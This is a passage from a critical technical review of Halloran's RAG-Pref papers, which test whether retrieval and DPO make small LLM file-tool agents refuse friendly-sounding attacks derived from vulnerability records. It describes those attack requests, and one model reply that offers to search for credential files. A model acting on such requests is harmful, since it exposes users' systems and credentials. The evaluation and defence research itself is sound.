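Chunking can separate part of an attack from the request that explains its purpose. A short request followed by a fixed refusal may fit into one chunk, but a long series of tool calls may be split across several. Some requests must also appear in more than one preference pair, since Halloran reports 4,410 pairs for 2,070 training requests. With $k$ at 2, two versions of the same request could fill both places.

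Identical refusals would matter less if the model only needed to see that refusing was allowed, but then a fixed refusal would work as well as a retrieved one, much as random examples gave Han's untuned model most of its gain. Halloran compares RAG-Pref with DPO, SafeDPO, OPAD and plain RAG, but none of these comparisons separates the benefit of having examples from the benefit of having the nearest ones. Testing random examples from the same two stores would separate them with almost no extra work.

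### The argument from contrastive information

Halloran's 2026 paper includes a theorem about why dispreferred examples should help. It concerns entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

If a model refuses half the time and complies the other half, the entropy of that choice is 1 bit. If it makes the same choice 95% of the time, the entropy is 0.29 bits.

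Let $X$ be the request, $Y$ the response, and $Z^w$ and $Z^l$ the retrieved preferred and dispreferred examples. Plain RAG reduces uncertainty about the response by

$$\Delta H_{\text{RAG}} = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z^w) = I(Y; Z^w \mid X)$$

The symbol $I$ stands for mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With both kinds of example, the reduction becomes

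$$\Delta H_{\text{RAG-Pref}} = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z^w, Z^l)$$

A standard rule for mutual information splits this into the contribution of the preferred examples and whatever the dispreferred examples add:

$$\Delta H_{\text{RAG-Pref}} = \Delta H_{\text{RAG}} + I(Y; Z^l \mid X, Z^w)$$

Halloran calls the last term contrastive information. Mutual information is never negative, so RAG-Pref reduces uncertainty at least as much as plain RAG does, and more whenever the dispreferred examples provide information that the preferred ones do not. For the same reason, the total reduction is at least as large as the contrastive information alone.

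The algebra is correct, but it isn't specific to refusal. Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, so it falls from 1 bit to 0.29 whether a model moves from an even split to refusing 95% of the time or to complying 95% of the time. The proof also doesn't use the labels "preferred" and "dispreferred", so the theorem would still hold if a developer mixed up the two stores and the model was instructed to copy the attacks.

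One of Halloran's sample replies shows why the direction matters. A user asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for temporary authenticated access, supposedly to check a few files. Without retrieval, the model prepared to explain its file tools. With RAG-Pref, it mentioned security and then offered to search the whole system for files whose names suggested credentials. The second reply is arguably more useful to an attacker. The idea of searching for credentials may have come from a dispreferred example, but one reply cannot establish that.

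The claim that RAG-Pref does strictly better than plain RAG comes close to assuming its conclusion. It requires dispreferred examples to provide non-redundant information about the response. In the proof's notation, this means $I(Y; Z^l \mid X, Z^w) > 0$, which is the result to be proved. Only an experiment can show whether and how a particular model reacts to examples of what to avoid.

There is a deeper problem with applying the theorem to a language model. The rule that extra information reduces uncertainty on average holds for variables that belong to one joint probability distribution. In that setting, the model's behaviour without examples would have to be an average of its behaviour with all the possible sets of examples $z$:

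$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

A model that receives no examples responds to a different prompt rather than computing this average, so its distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ need not match the average. Suppose a model complies with an attack 95% of the time without examples and 50% of the time with them. The examples make the model safer but raise its uncertainty from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. A real model can behave this way, even though the theorem appears to rule it out.

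Suppose the variables did share a joint distribution. RAG-Pref's search is effectively deterministic, so a request always retrieves the same examples as long as the stores stay the same. $X$ therefore determines $Z^w$ and $Z^l$, and the examples add no information once $X$ is given. Both $\Delta H_{\text{RAG}}$ and the contrastive information are then zero, and the theorem reduces to $0 \ge 0$. The examples can still change the model's behavior by changing its prompt, but the theorem's quantities do not capture that effect.

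### Measuring the contrastive share

Halloran also tried to measure how much of the reduction in uncertainty comes from the dispreferred examples. He calculated

$$\frac{\Delta H_{\text{RAG-Pref}} - \Delta H_{\text{RAG}}}{\Delta H_{\text{RAG-Pref}}}$$

If preferred examples lowered the entropy from 2.0 to 1.6 and both kinds together lowered it to 1.5, the reductions would be 0.4 and 0.5, and the share due to adding the examples to avoid would be 20%. Reductions of 0.004 and 0.005 would also give 20%, so the share does not measure the size of the effect.

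The measurements come from AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, two tests in which another language model grades conversational answers. They don't involve agents or refusals. Halloran used five versions of Llama3-8B, each with different post-training, and filled the stores with examples from UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferred and dispreferred answers.

Versions of the 2026 paper differ widely on how much of the reduction in uncertainty comes from dispreferred examples. One gives a share of 0.07% to 0.68%, which would make it hard to credit contrastive information with any large change in behaviour. Another gives 16.3% to 61.8%, with averages of 29.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and 31.9% on MT-Bench. These figures are too far apart to support the explanation that contrastive information changes behaviour.

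The way Halloran measured entropy is also a problem. He estimated it from perplexity, which reflects how improbable the model found the tokens in a response. This works if the responses are random samples from the model, but he ran both benchmarks with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If the next token has three possible values, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 using natural logarithms. Greedy decoding picks the first value, which gives $-\log 0.7$, or 0.36. If the perplexities came from these greedy responses, they understate the uncertainty by an amount that can differ from one prompt to another.

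RAG-Pref also puts twice as many examples in the prompt as plain RAG for the same $k$. Some of the measured share could come from the extra examples. A fairer comparison would give plain RAG 16 preferred answers and RAG-Pref eight of each kind.

Halloran suggests that plain RAG sometimes lowers performance because it lacks contrastive information. His evidence is that the highest share, 61.8%, belongs to a model that plain RAG failed to improve on AlpacaEval 2. That model had received only supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers without comparing good with bad. Plain RAG lowered its length-adjusted score but raised its unadjusted one. Plain RAG lowered a score in only one other case, on MT-Bench, for a model trained with a DPO variant called SimPO. The share there was 18.5%, the lowest of the five models on that benchmark. The two cases point in opposite directions, so they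 do not support the suggestion.

### A reminder of earlier training?

RAG-Pref also helps models that Halloran has already trained with DPO, and he explains this differently. He reasons that retrieval acts as a "test-time reminder" of what these models learned in training, since the stores and the DPO training use the same data and retrieval therefore gives the models no new information. In his example, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still agreed to the request about server logs after DPO alone. With RAG-Pref alone, it was more cautious but still offered to look for the information. With both, it refused and warned about reading logs without permission.

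This idea is reasonable, but retrieval may add information even when it reuses the DPO training data. DPO adjusts the probabilities of responses and does not give the model a copy of the training pairs to consult, so a pair that barely changed the weights may still be informative when the model reads it in full. In that case, retrieval would be supplying information the model did not learn in training, rather than reminding it of something it had learned. RAG-Pref also increased refusals in models that had not received Halloran's DPO training, so reminding cannot be the whole explanation.

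A larger gain in the trained models also would not show that the examples help them remember their training. Suppose a model refuses an attack 1.8% of the time, and retrieved examples add 2 to the log-odds of refusal. The refusal rate rises to 11.9%, a gain of about 10 percentage points. DPO alone adds 1.5 to the log-odds, which raises the rate from 1.8% to 7.6%. If the examples add the same 2 to the log-odds after DPO, the rate rises to 37.8%, a gain of about 30 points. The gain triples even though the examples have the same effect on the log-odds and the model remembers nothing.

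A better test would split the attacks into two halves with similar topics and train the model with DPO on only one half. For each new attack, the researcher would retrieve examples from either the trained half or the other half, keeping their distance from the new attack about equal. If RAG-Pref works by reminding the model of its training, examples from the trained half should increase refusals more. If both halves work equally well, the model is probably learning from the examples as it reads them.

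It would also help to train a second copy of the model on preference pairs unrelated to file attacks, then give both copies the same retrieved examples. If the second copy gained just as much on the log-odds scale, memory of the particular attacks could not explain the effect. Adding a new kind of attack to the store may be enough if the model learns from the examples directly, but developers will also need to train the model on that attack if retrieval only helps it recall its training.

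## The 2025 test on falsely benign requests to a file-handling agent

In May 2025, Halloran tested whether DPO, RAG-Pref or both could get small open models to refuse falsely benign attacks on an agent with file tools. He used eight models: six with one to 14 billion parameters, and retrained copies of two of those. His paper begins with attacks planted in a web page, but every harmful request in the refusal tests comes from the user.

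### From vulnerability records to friendly requests

The attacks come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue, a public list of known security flaws. It held 291,161 records in April 2025, and Halloran kept the 34,391 that concerned malicious code execution, remote access, credential theft or Linux. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then turned each record into a series of Linux commands and judged whether the ten file tools could carry out the same attack. That left 1,150 feasible attacks, about 3% of the records Halloran had kept. GPT-4o translated these into tool calls and wrote a friendly request for each.

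The resulting dataset, MCP-FBAs, has 1,035 attacks and 1,035 harmless requests for training, and 115 attacks and 171 harmless requests for testing. To get the harmless requests, Halloran asked Claude for useful things that a student, a business executive or someone in another role might want from each tool, then checked them by hand. For the attacks, he checked 30 outputs from each step while writing GPT-4o's instructions, and a random 100 at the end.

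GPT-4o judged from text alone whether the attacks were feasible, and nobody ran them. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*, which uses the same attacks, treats attack success as outside its scope. A refusal rate therefore does not show how often attacks would succeed, because a model that does not refuse may misunderstand the request and do something useless but harmless.

The training and test attacks may also be very similar. Vulnerability catalogues often contain several records for related flaws in one product, and Halloran describes no step to keep related records on the same side of the split. Near-duplicates would help both methods, but probably RAG-Pref more, because it searches for close matches.

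### What the judge counts as a refusal

Halloran tested eight models in four settings and collected ten responses to each request, so he needed software to identify the refusals. He wanted a judge that would not label any response to the harmless test requests as a refusal, but would recognise common refusals, including 20 he sampled from the tested models. Several existing judges failed because they labelled ordinary helpful replies as refusals.

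In his solution, a small classifier trained on examples of refusals first labels the responses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B then reviews the responses to harmless requests that the classifier labeled as refusals and the responses to attacks that it labeled as acceptances.

The second stage can therefore only improve the scores. Suppose a model replies to an attack by warning about security and then offering to search for the passwords, and the classifier mistakes the warning for a refusal. The second stage doesn't check that reply, so the mistake remains. If the classifier makes the same mistake on a harmless request, the second stage can correct it. This could favour RAG-Pref in particular, because its examples sometimes made models discuss security without refusing.

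It is also unclear which attack responses went to the second-stage judge. The 2025 paper refers to "strict acceptances", which would normally mean requests where the classifier found no refusal in any of the ten responses. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* describes a check on every response that the classifier does not label as a refusal. Under the first reading, if the classifier caught nine refusals and missed the tenth, the error would never be corrected and the request's strict score would be too low. The judge is also one of the eight models tested, so it sometimes graded its own responses.

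### Strict, majority and mean refusal rates

A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Halloran sampled ten responses to each request and summarised them in three ways. If $r_i$ is the number of refusals among the ten responses to harmful request $i$, and there are $n$ such requests, the rates are

$$\text{strict} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[r_i = 10], \qquad \text{majority} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[r_i > 5], \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{r_i}{10}$$

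The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. (Halloran's printed formulas divide by the number of all requests, harmless ones included. With 115 attacks among 286 test requests, no model could then score above 40%, so he must have divided by the attacks alone.)

Five invented requests show how far apart the rates can be.

| Request | Refusals out of ten | Counts towards strict rate | Counts towards majority rate |
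|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 9 | No | Yes |
| C | 8 | No | Yes |
| D | 6 | No | Yes |
| E | 2 | No | No |

The model refused in 35 of 50 responses, so its mean refusal rate is 70%. Its majority rate is 80%, and its strict refusal rate is 20%.

Halloran prefers the strict rate because a single successful attack can give someone access to a computer. The strict rate is the right choice when an attacker can repeat a request until it works, but the mean better estimates the risk from an attacker with one attempt.

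The strict rate also depends on how many responses the researcher samples. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time has a 60% chance of refusing it 10 times in a row, but only an 8% chance of refusing it 50 times in a row. Strict rates from two studies are comparable only if both sampled the same number of responses.

### Results by model

Without any defence, the models refused few attacks consistently. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did best, with a strict rate of 23.8%, and was also best after DPO, at about 34%. The table gives strict rates for this model and the largest one tested.

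| Model | No defence | DPO | RAG-Pref | DPO and RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | About 34% | 73.4% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | About 1.8% | Little or no gain | 19.3% | 24.8% |

The 1.8% is an inference. Halloran reports that RAG-Pref raised this model's rate more than tenfold and the combination more than 13-fold, which fits two requests out of 109. The number 109 is also an inference. None of the strict rates in the table corresponds to a whole number of requests out of 115, but they all fit 109, allowing for a little loose rounding (79.8%, for instance, is 87 of 109). Six test attacks are probably missing from the results, and the paper does not mention it.

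RAG-Pref increased refusals far more than DPO did for both models. The benefit of combining them is less certain. Adding DPO to RAG-Pref raised strict refusals from 80 to 87 out of 109 requests for the Llama model and from 21 to 27 for the DeepSeek model. Chance alone would often produce a gap of seven if the results with and without DPO were independent samples. Because both sets of results come from the same requests, a proper test would need the results for each request.

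The combined Llama model failed to refuse 22 of the 109 requests at least once, although it looks almost perfectly safe by the other two measures. Its mean refusal rate is 97%, and its majority rate is 99.1%, which means it complied at least half the time with only one request.

Its mean refusal rate of 97% implies about 33 failures among 1,090 responses. At least five of them were on the one request that failed the majority test, which leaves at most about 28 for the other 21 requests that got through. Most of those 21 must have got through only once or twice in ten attempts. With more attempts, some of the 87 apparently safe requests would probably get through.

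The DeepSeek model with RAG-Pref had a mean rate of 64.3% and a majority rate of 66.1%. Halloran imagines a developer who requires a safety score of 60% before releasing an agent. The DeepSeek model would pass by either measure, although it consistently refused fewer than one attack in five.

#### Where DPO did better

DPO beat RAG-Pref on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, and on the retrained copies of both. After DPO, Llama-3.2-1B had a strict rate of 23.9%, close to that of the much larger Llama-3.1-8B with no defence. Halloran concludes that the smaller models gained more from training. One plausible reason is that small models are poor at generalising from a few good and bad examples to a new request, which DPO does not require them to do while answering.

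Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Gemma-2-2B is smaller than Qwen2.5-3B, yet RAG-Pref more than doubled the strict rate that Gemma reached with DPO, so a developer could not have predicted the better method from the number of parameters.

Halloran also concludes that models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method often used for reasoning models, are very poor at learning to refuse. On average, DPO raised their strict rates by 45%, compared with 87% across all eight models. But his GRPO group combines two different kinds of model. DeepSeek made two of them by training smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1. Halloran made the other two by applying GRPO to Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B with school math problems. DPO raised the DeepSeek pair's strict rates only slightly, but it beat RAG-Pref on Halloran's pair.

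The DeepSeek models may have a more specific problem. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and in Halloran's sample replies that reasoning is often about how to help the user. The fixed refusal in his training data has no reasoning before it. Training that makes this refusal more likely as an immediate reply might have little effect once the model has started reasoning about how to help. Training on examples in which the reasoning leads to a refusal would test this.

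#### Plain RAG made the best model worse

Halloran also tested the original models with plain RAG, using an example store that held only harmless requests. RAG-Pref's strict rate was on average 11.3 times that of plain RAG, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 for Gemma-2-2B to 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. Since Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.4% with RAG-Pref, its rate with plain RAG must have been about 1.8%, far below its 23.8% with no examples.

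Retrieving examples from the wrong store nearly eliminated this model's refusals. The result supports including examples of attacks, but it does not establish that they must be labelled as things to avoid, because Halloran did not test a store that mixed correct tool calls with refusals. Such a store would show the model how to decline without showing it any bad responses.

### Averages that do not add up

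The paper's main claims are average percentage gains of 87% for DPO and 247% for RAG-Pref. These averages give the most weight to models that refused almost nothing at the start. A model that goes from two strict refusals to 21 gains 950%, while Llama-3.1-8B gained 208% by going from 26 to 80, a much larger improvement in practice. Halloran reports a 465% gain for the two methods combined, but in one place this is the gain over models already trained with DPO, and in another it appears to be the gain over the original models.

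He also reports average strict rates of 6.7% for DPO, 12.2% for RAG-Pref and 24.1% for both. The figure for DPO cannot be an ordinary mean over eight models. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 34% and Llama-3.2-1B scored 23.9%, and even if the other six had refused nothing, the mean would be

$$\frac{34 + 23.9}{8} \approx 7.2\%$$

The reported 6.7% is also lower than the 8.5% he gives for the models before training, although he writes that DPO improved most of them. A median or a geometric mean could be that low, but the paper mentions neither.

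The 12.2% average for RAG-Pref is possible but odd. Across eight models, it implies a total of 97.6 points, and the two models in the table account for 92.7 of them. The other six would total only 4.9 points, even though they include Gemma-2-2B, whose improvement Halloran calls impressive. The rates for individual models are a safer guide than any of these averages, and they support the narrower claim that RAG-Pref helped some models a great deal while others gained more from DPO.

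### How hard were the harmless requests?

Halloran ran the same models on the 171 harmless test requests to check for false refusals. Strict acceptance was near-perfect in every setting, and no model became noticeably more likely to decline ordinary file tasks.

The test was probably easy, because Halloran's collection method did not target harmless tasks that look like attacks, such as an administrator's search for passwords accidentally left in a log. A guardrail that refused that search could still do well on this test. MCP-FBAs has no tool-use equivalent of XSTest or OR-Bench.

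The two kinds of request may also differ in style. GPT-4o wrote the attacks under instructions to make them friendly, while Claude wrote the harmless requests and Halloran edited them to sound like a real user. In the attacks that he quotes, the user asks for "a quick check" or "just a quick peek". If such phrases are common in the attacks and rare in the harmless requests, a model could separate the two by phrasing alone. DPO could teach the model to refuse that tone, and RAG-Pref's search could match attacks to one another by their wording. A researcher could test for this by having one model write both sets in the same friendly style and checking whether the results hold.

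The choice of judge weakens the result further. Halloran selected a judge that accepted all the responses to the harmless test set, because other judges had labeled helpful replies as refusals. A high acceptance rate on that set therefore partly reflects how he chose the judge, and is not independent evidence that the models stayed helpful.

Acceptance is also a weaker standard than helpfulness. A model that agrees to read a file and then calls the tool for overwriting it has still accepted the request. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't measure whether models chose the right tool, which would be useful to know because RAG-Pref puts incorrect or harmful tool calls in the prompt.

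### Whether DPO had a fair trial

The comparison between RAG-Pref and DPO depends on how well the DPO model was trained. Halloran adapted his training recipe from two earlier projects, Zephyr for DPO and LIMA for training on small, high-quality datasets. He used 4,410 preference pairs, 15 epochs (passes through the data) and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The 4,410 may be a misprint for 4,140, which would be two pairs for each of the 2,070 training requests.

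He did not train all of a model's weights. He used QLoRA, a memory-saving form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose scaled product is added to it:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

The number of columns in $B$ is the rank, which was 16 here. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at low precision.

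#### The learning rate

Halloran's learning rate looks low for LoRA. The AI company Thinking Machines says in its guide, *lora primer*, that LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, and that people often forget to raise it when they switch. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found a similar gap in training on code and mathematics, where the best LoRA rates were ten and 20 times the best rates for full fine-tuning. No other LoRA rate reached 90% of the best one's performance.

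Two recent papers on preference training also use much higher learning rates for LoRA than Halloran did. *BA-DPO* (2026) uses his rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, only for full fine-tuning of a small model. For LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it uses $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which reproduced the behaviour of full fine-tuning in a calibration test. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains models of up to 14 billion parameters with LoRA at rank 16, as Halloran did, but at a rate of $10^{-4}$, which is 200 times his and was chosen on held-out examples. The two papers' LoRA rates differ by a factor of 20, so there is no single correct value.

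The LoRA rank probably doesn't explain the gap. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains why the best LoRA learning rate hardly depends on rank under the usual scaling.

A low learning rate matters less when training runs longer, and Halloran's 15 epochs took about 15,000 updates, whereas *BA-DPO* used 1,000. With the AdamW optimiser, the size of an update depends mostly on the learning rate, so the rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough limit on how far the weights can move. This comes to 0.0075 for Halloran and 0.005 for *BA-DPO*. The calculation ignores changes in the rate during training and differences in how the two projects scaled their LoRA matrices, but it suggests that Halloran's models were not simply undertrained by the standard of *BA-DPO*. At the other paper's rate of $10^{-4}$, training would reach 0.0075 after only 75 updates.

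#### The checks on DPO

In the first of two checks, Halloran trained Llama-3.2-1B with the standard DPO loss and nine alternatives. The standard loss gave the highest strict rate, 23.9%, which was on average 2.1 times that of the others. This makes it less likely that he chose a poor loss. However, he describes a single recipe for all DPO runs, which would have put any loss that needed a different learning rate at a disadvantage.

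*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-tested nine variants of LoRA that earlier papers had presented as improvements. After a thorough search over learning rates, the variants and ordinary LoRA reached similar peak performance. One variant needed a learning rate less than a tenth of ordinary LoRA's, so comparing the two at one shared rate would have been misleading.

For his second check, Halloran extended the training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 15 epochs to 90 (a sixfold increase, though he calls it fourfold). The training loss had levelled off within the first 15. After both 30 and 90 epochs, the strict rate was about double that of the original model, or roughly four requests out of 109, compared with 21 for RAG-Pref.

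This is fairly good evidence that more of the same training would not have made DPO work on that model. It is weaker evidence about DPO in general, because Halloran chose one of the models that DPO had helped least. A flat loss also doesn't mean that the model had learned to refuse, because the DPO loss can fall without the refusal becoming more likely.

The preference pairs make that a real possibility here. Their dispreferred responses to attacks are tool calls, but in Halloran's sample replies the models mostly comply in ordinary prose, by offering to look through the logs or asking which folder to start with. DPO may have made the tool calls less likely while leaving the prose replies almost as likely as before. A common remedy is to sample replies from the model and use the compliant ones as the dispreferred responses. Changing the loss function or adding epochs could not reveal this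 problem, because every run used the same pairs.

Halloran reports no tests of other learning rates, ranks or values of the drift penalty $\beta$ for DPO. He does not report tuning RAG-Pref either, so he did not obviously favour his own method. But DPO has more settings to get wrong, and a poorly chosen setting is harder to notice than a bad prompt.

RAG-Pref's lead of nearly 40 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B is large enough that it could remain after better training, but these runs can't settle that. The most useful experiment would train that model at several learning rates between $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$ and choose the best rate using attacks held out from the training set. A second experiment could use the model's own replies as dispreferred responses. The code released with *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* includes the training commands, which would make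 both experiments easier to run.

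## The 2026 comparison with DPO, SafeDPO and OPAD

In 2026 Halloran extended the comparison to SafeDPO, the variant of DPO that uses safety labels, and OPAD, which needs no training. He kept the attacks and the DPO recipe but reported results for five models instead of eight. In 2025 DPO had produced more strict refusals than RAG-Pref on four of the eight models, and three of those four are missing from the new comparison. Two were copies that Halloran had retrained himself, so it makes sense to leave them out of a test of widely used models. The third is Qwen2.5-3B, and the paper does not explain its absence.

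Halloran published the comparison on 11 May 2026 as *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* and later retitled it *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The website of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lists the paper three times for 2026 under its original title, without naming a workshop or track. A main-conference paper would normally be listed once, so the three listings suggest that it appeared at workshops, where review is usually lighter, but they don't confirm this.

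### How OPAD changes the next token

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, designed OPAD for models that know enough to follow an instruction but follow it only partly. The developer writes a principle $c$, such as a description of a harmless answer. At each step the model calculates the probabilities of the next token twice, once with the principle in the prompt and once without it. OPAD then raises the probability of the tokens that the principle favoured:

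$$p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})\; e^{\,r_t/\beta}, \qquad r_t = \sum_{s=t-1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, c, y_{<s})}{\pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_{<s})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the adjustment stronger. The reward $r_t$ covers the current token and the one before it. But the model has already chosen the earlier token, so that part of the reward is the same for every candidate and cancels when $Z$ rescales the probabilities. If $\pi_c$ is the probability with the principle and $\pi_0$ the probability without it, the formula reduces to

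$$p(y_t) \propto \pi_c(y_t)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Halloran gives a different formula for the reward, which covers the whole response so far. The extra terms cancel for the same reason, so the two formulas describe the same method.

Suppose the first token of a reply to an attack must be "Sure" or "Sorry", and $\beta$ is 1, the value Zhu and colleagues used for general tasks.

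| Next token | Without the principle | With the principle | Ratio | Probability with principle × ratio | After OPAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| "Sorry" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The principle alone multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by 2.67, from 0.25 to 0.67. With $\beta$ at 1, OPAD multiplies them by 2.67 again, to 1.78. With $\beta$ at 2, the second factor would be the square root of 2.67, and the odds would end at 1.09, a probability of 0.52. Lowering $\beta$ strengthens the adjustment but can worsen the results. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, OPAD won far more comparisons than it lost with $\beta$ at 1 or 2, but at 0.5 it lost 48.8% and won 39.0%.

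OPAD can only amplify a change that the principle has already made to the model's probabilities. If a model doesn't associate a friendly request to look through some logs with harm, its probabilities will be almost the same with and without the principle, and OPAD will do very little.

Halloran used the harmlessness version of OPAD's official code, which relies on a general principle not written for agents with file tools. RAG-Pref could draw on examples from 2,070 requests about such tools. The comparison therefore tests methods that also had different information. One way to separate the two effects would be to use the retrieved examples as $c$, so that OPAD amplified whatever effect they had. Another would be to put the harmlessness principle in the prompt and leave the token probabilities unchanged, since some of OPAD's effect may come from the principle itself.

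### Refusal rates for five models

The table gives mean refusal rates, as percentages, from *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs*. Gemma-2-2B has no OPAD results because Halloran could not get OPAD to run on it.

| Model | No defence | DPO | SafeDPO | OPAD | DPO + OPAD | SafeDPO + OPAD | RAG-Pref | DPO + RAG-Pref | SafeDPO + RAG-Pref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 45 | 47 | – | – | – | 63 | 74 | 75 |
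| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 43 | 45 | 43 | 47 | 37 | 95 | 97 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 31 | 40 | 59 | 61 | 66 | 28 | 58 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 13 | 44 | 47 | 45 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 18 | 19 | 41 | 44 | 46 | 64 | 68 | 64 |

The average over the five models is 22% with no defence, 30% after DPO, 33% after SafeDPO and 62% with RAG-Pref. Combining RAG-Pref with DPO gives 71%, and with SafeDPO 77%. RAG-Pref alone adds about 39 percentage points, compared with 8 for DPO and 10 for SafeDPO.

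Halloran mostly reports ratios. By his count, RAG-Pref multiplies a model's refusal rate by 3 on average and DPO by 1.4. Like the 2025 averages, these ratios favour models with low initial refusal rates. RAG-Pref multiplied the refusal rate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by 4.2 and that of Llama-3.1-8B by 2.7, but afterwards the DeepSeek model still failed to refuse 41% of the time and the Llama model 5%.

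Halloran's claim that RAG-Pref's improvement is 1.8 times OPAD's does not follow from the table. On the four models tested with both, RAG-Pref multiplied the refusal rate by an average of 3.2 and OPAD by 2.7, which makes RAG-Pref's improvement about 1.2 times as large. In percentage points, the averages on those models are 62% for RAG-Pref and 47% for OPAD. RAG-Pref is still ahead, but OPAD is closer than Halloran suggests, especially as it had no examples of the attacks.

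Training with DPO or SafeDPO changed the two DeepSeek models' refusal rates by at most three points in either direction, whereas OPAD added 25 to 30 points and RAG-Pref added 45 to 48. So these models can refuse falsely benign attacks when the prompt gives them a reason to. This fits the suspicion that Halloran's preference pairs, which had fixed refusals and no reasoning, were a poor way to teach reasoning models.

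#### The smallest model

Llama-3.2-1B is an exception to the general pattern. DPO alone (31%) scores slightly higher than RAG-Pref alone (28%), SafeDPO scores 40%, and OPAD scores higher than all three at 59%. OPAD combined with DPO also scores slightly higher than RAG-Pref combined with DPO.

Zhu and colleagues had already found that OPAD helped Llama-3.2-1B more than Llama-3.1-8B. They had a judge model compare replies to prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. On Llama-3.2-1B, the judge preferred OPAD to the same principle in an ordinary prompt 29.8% of the time and the ordinary prompt 14.0% of the time, with the rest ties. On Llama-3.1-8B, it preferred OPAD 19.5% of the time and the ordinary prompt 16.5%. The larger model presumably follows the principle well enough without OPAD. But OPAD does not help every small model this much. On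 Pythia-2.8B, an older model, it was barely better than using no principle at all.

RAG-Pref, by contrast, may need a larger model. To use its examples, a model has to work out which of several old requests a new one resembles, and a model with one billion parameters may not often succeed.

After SafeDPO training, however, the same small model reached 88% with RAG-Pref. RAG-Pref added 0.8 to the log-odds of refusal in the untrained model, 1.1 after DPO and 2.4 after SafeDPO, so the larger gain is not just an effect of the percentage scale. This is the best evidence in the paper that training and retrieval can strengthen each other, but it comes from one model, and Halloran does not report repeated training runs.

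SafeDPO's good average also depends on Llama-3.2-1B. The other four models average 70% with RAG-Pref alone, 75% with DPO added and 74% with SafeDPO added. On the two DeepSeek models, SafeDPO contributed nothing.

SafeDPO's training probably differed from DPO's here only by adding a margin that pushes refusals and harmful tool calls further apart. The refusals and the tool calls for harmless requests should all be labelled "safe", and only the harmful tool calls "unsafe", which would leave SafeDPO no pairs to swap or drop. The stronger push towards refusal might well raise false refusals too. The 2026 paper does not report results on the 171 harmless test requests from 2025, so there are no false refusal rates for SafeDPO or OPAD on file tasks.

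### How precise the rates are

With 115 test attacks, a rate of 64% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{115}} \approx 0.088$$

The nine-point margin is based on counting each attack as a single observation, although Halloran sampled ten responses to each. If every attack had the same 64% chance of a refusal, the 1,150 responses would be independent and the margin would shrink to 2.8 points. But the strict rate would then be about 1%, and in 2025 it was 19.3% for this model with RAG-Pref. Some attacks must be much easier to refuse than others, so the true margin is between 2.8 and nine points. Nine points is a sensible margin to use, particularly because some of the 115 attacks may be near-copies of each other.

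By that standard, the three-point gaps on Llama-3.2-1B, between DPO and RAG-Pref and between the two combinations with DPO, mean little. On the three larger models, RAG-Pref leads DPO by 44 to 52 points, which is far too much to be chance.

The rates are also means, and in 2025 the mean rates were well above the strict rates. No strict rates exist for SafeDPO or OPAD. If every attack had the same chance of getting past the small Llama model with SafeDPO and RAG-Pref, its mean rate of 88% would correspond to a strict rate of 28%. The actual strict rate is probably higher because attacks differ in difficulty, but how much higher is unknown.

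### What the comparison with plain RAG isolates

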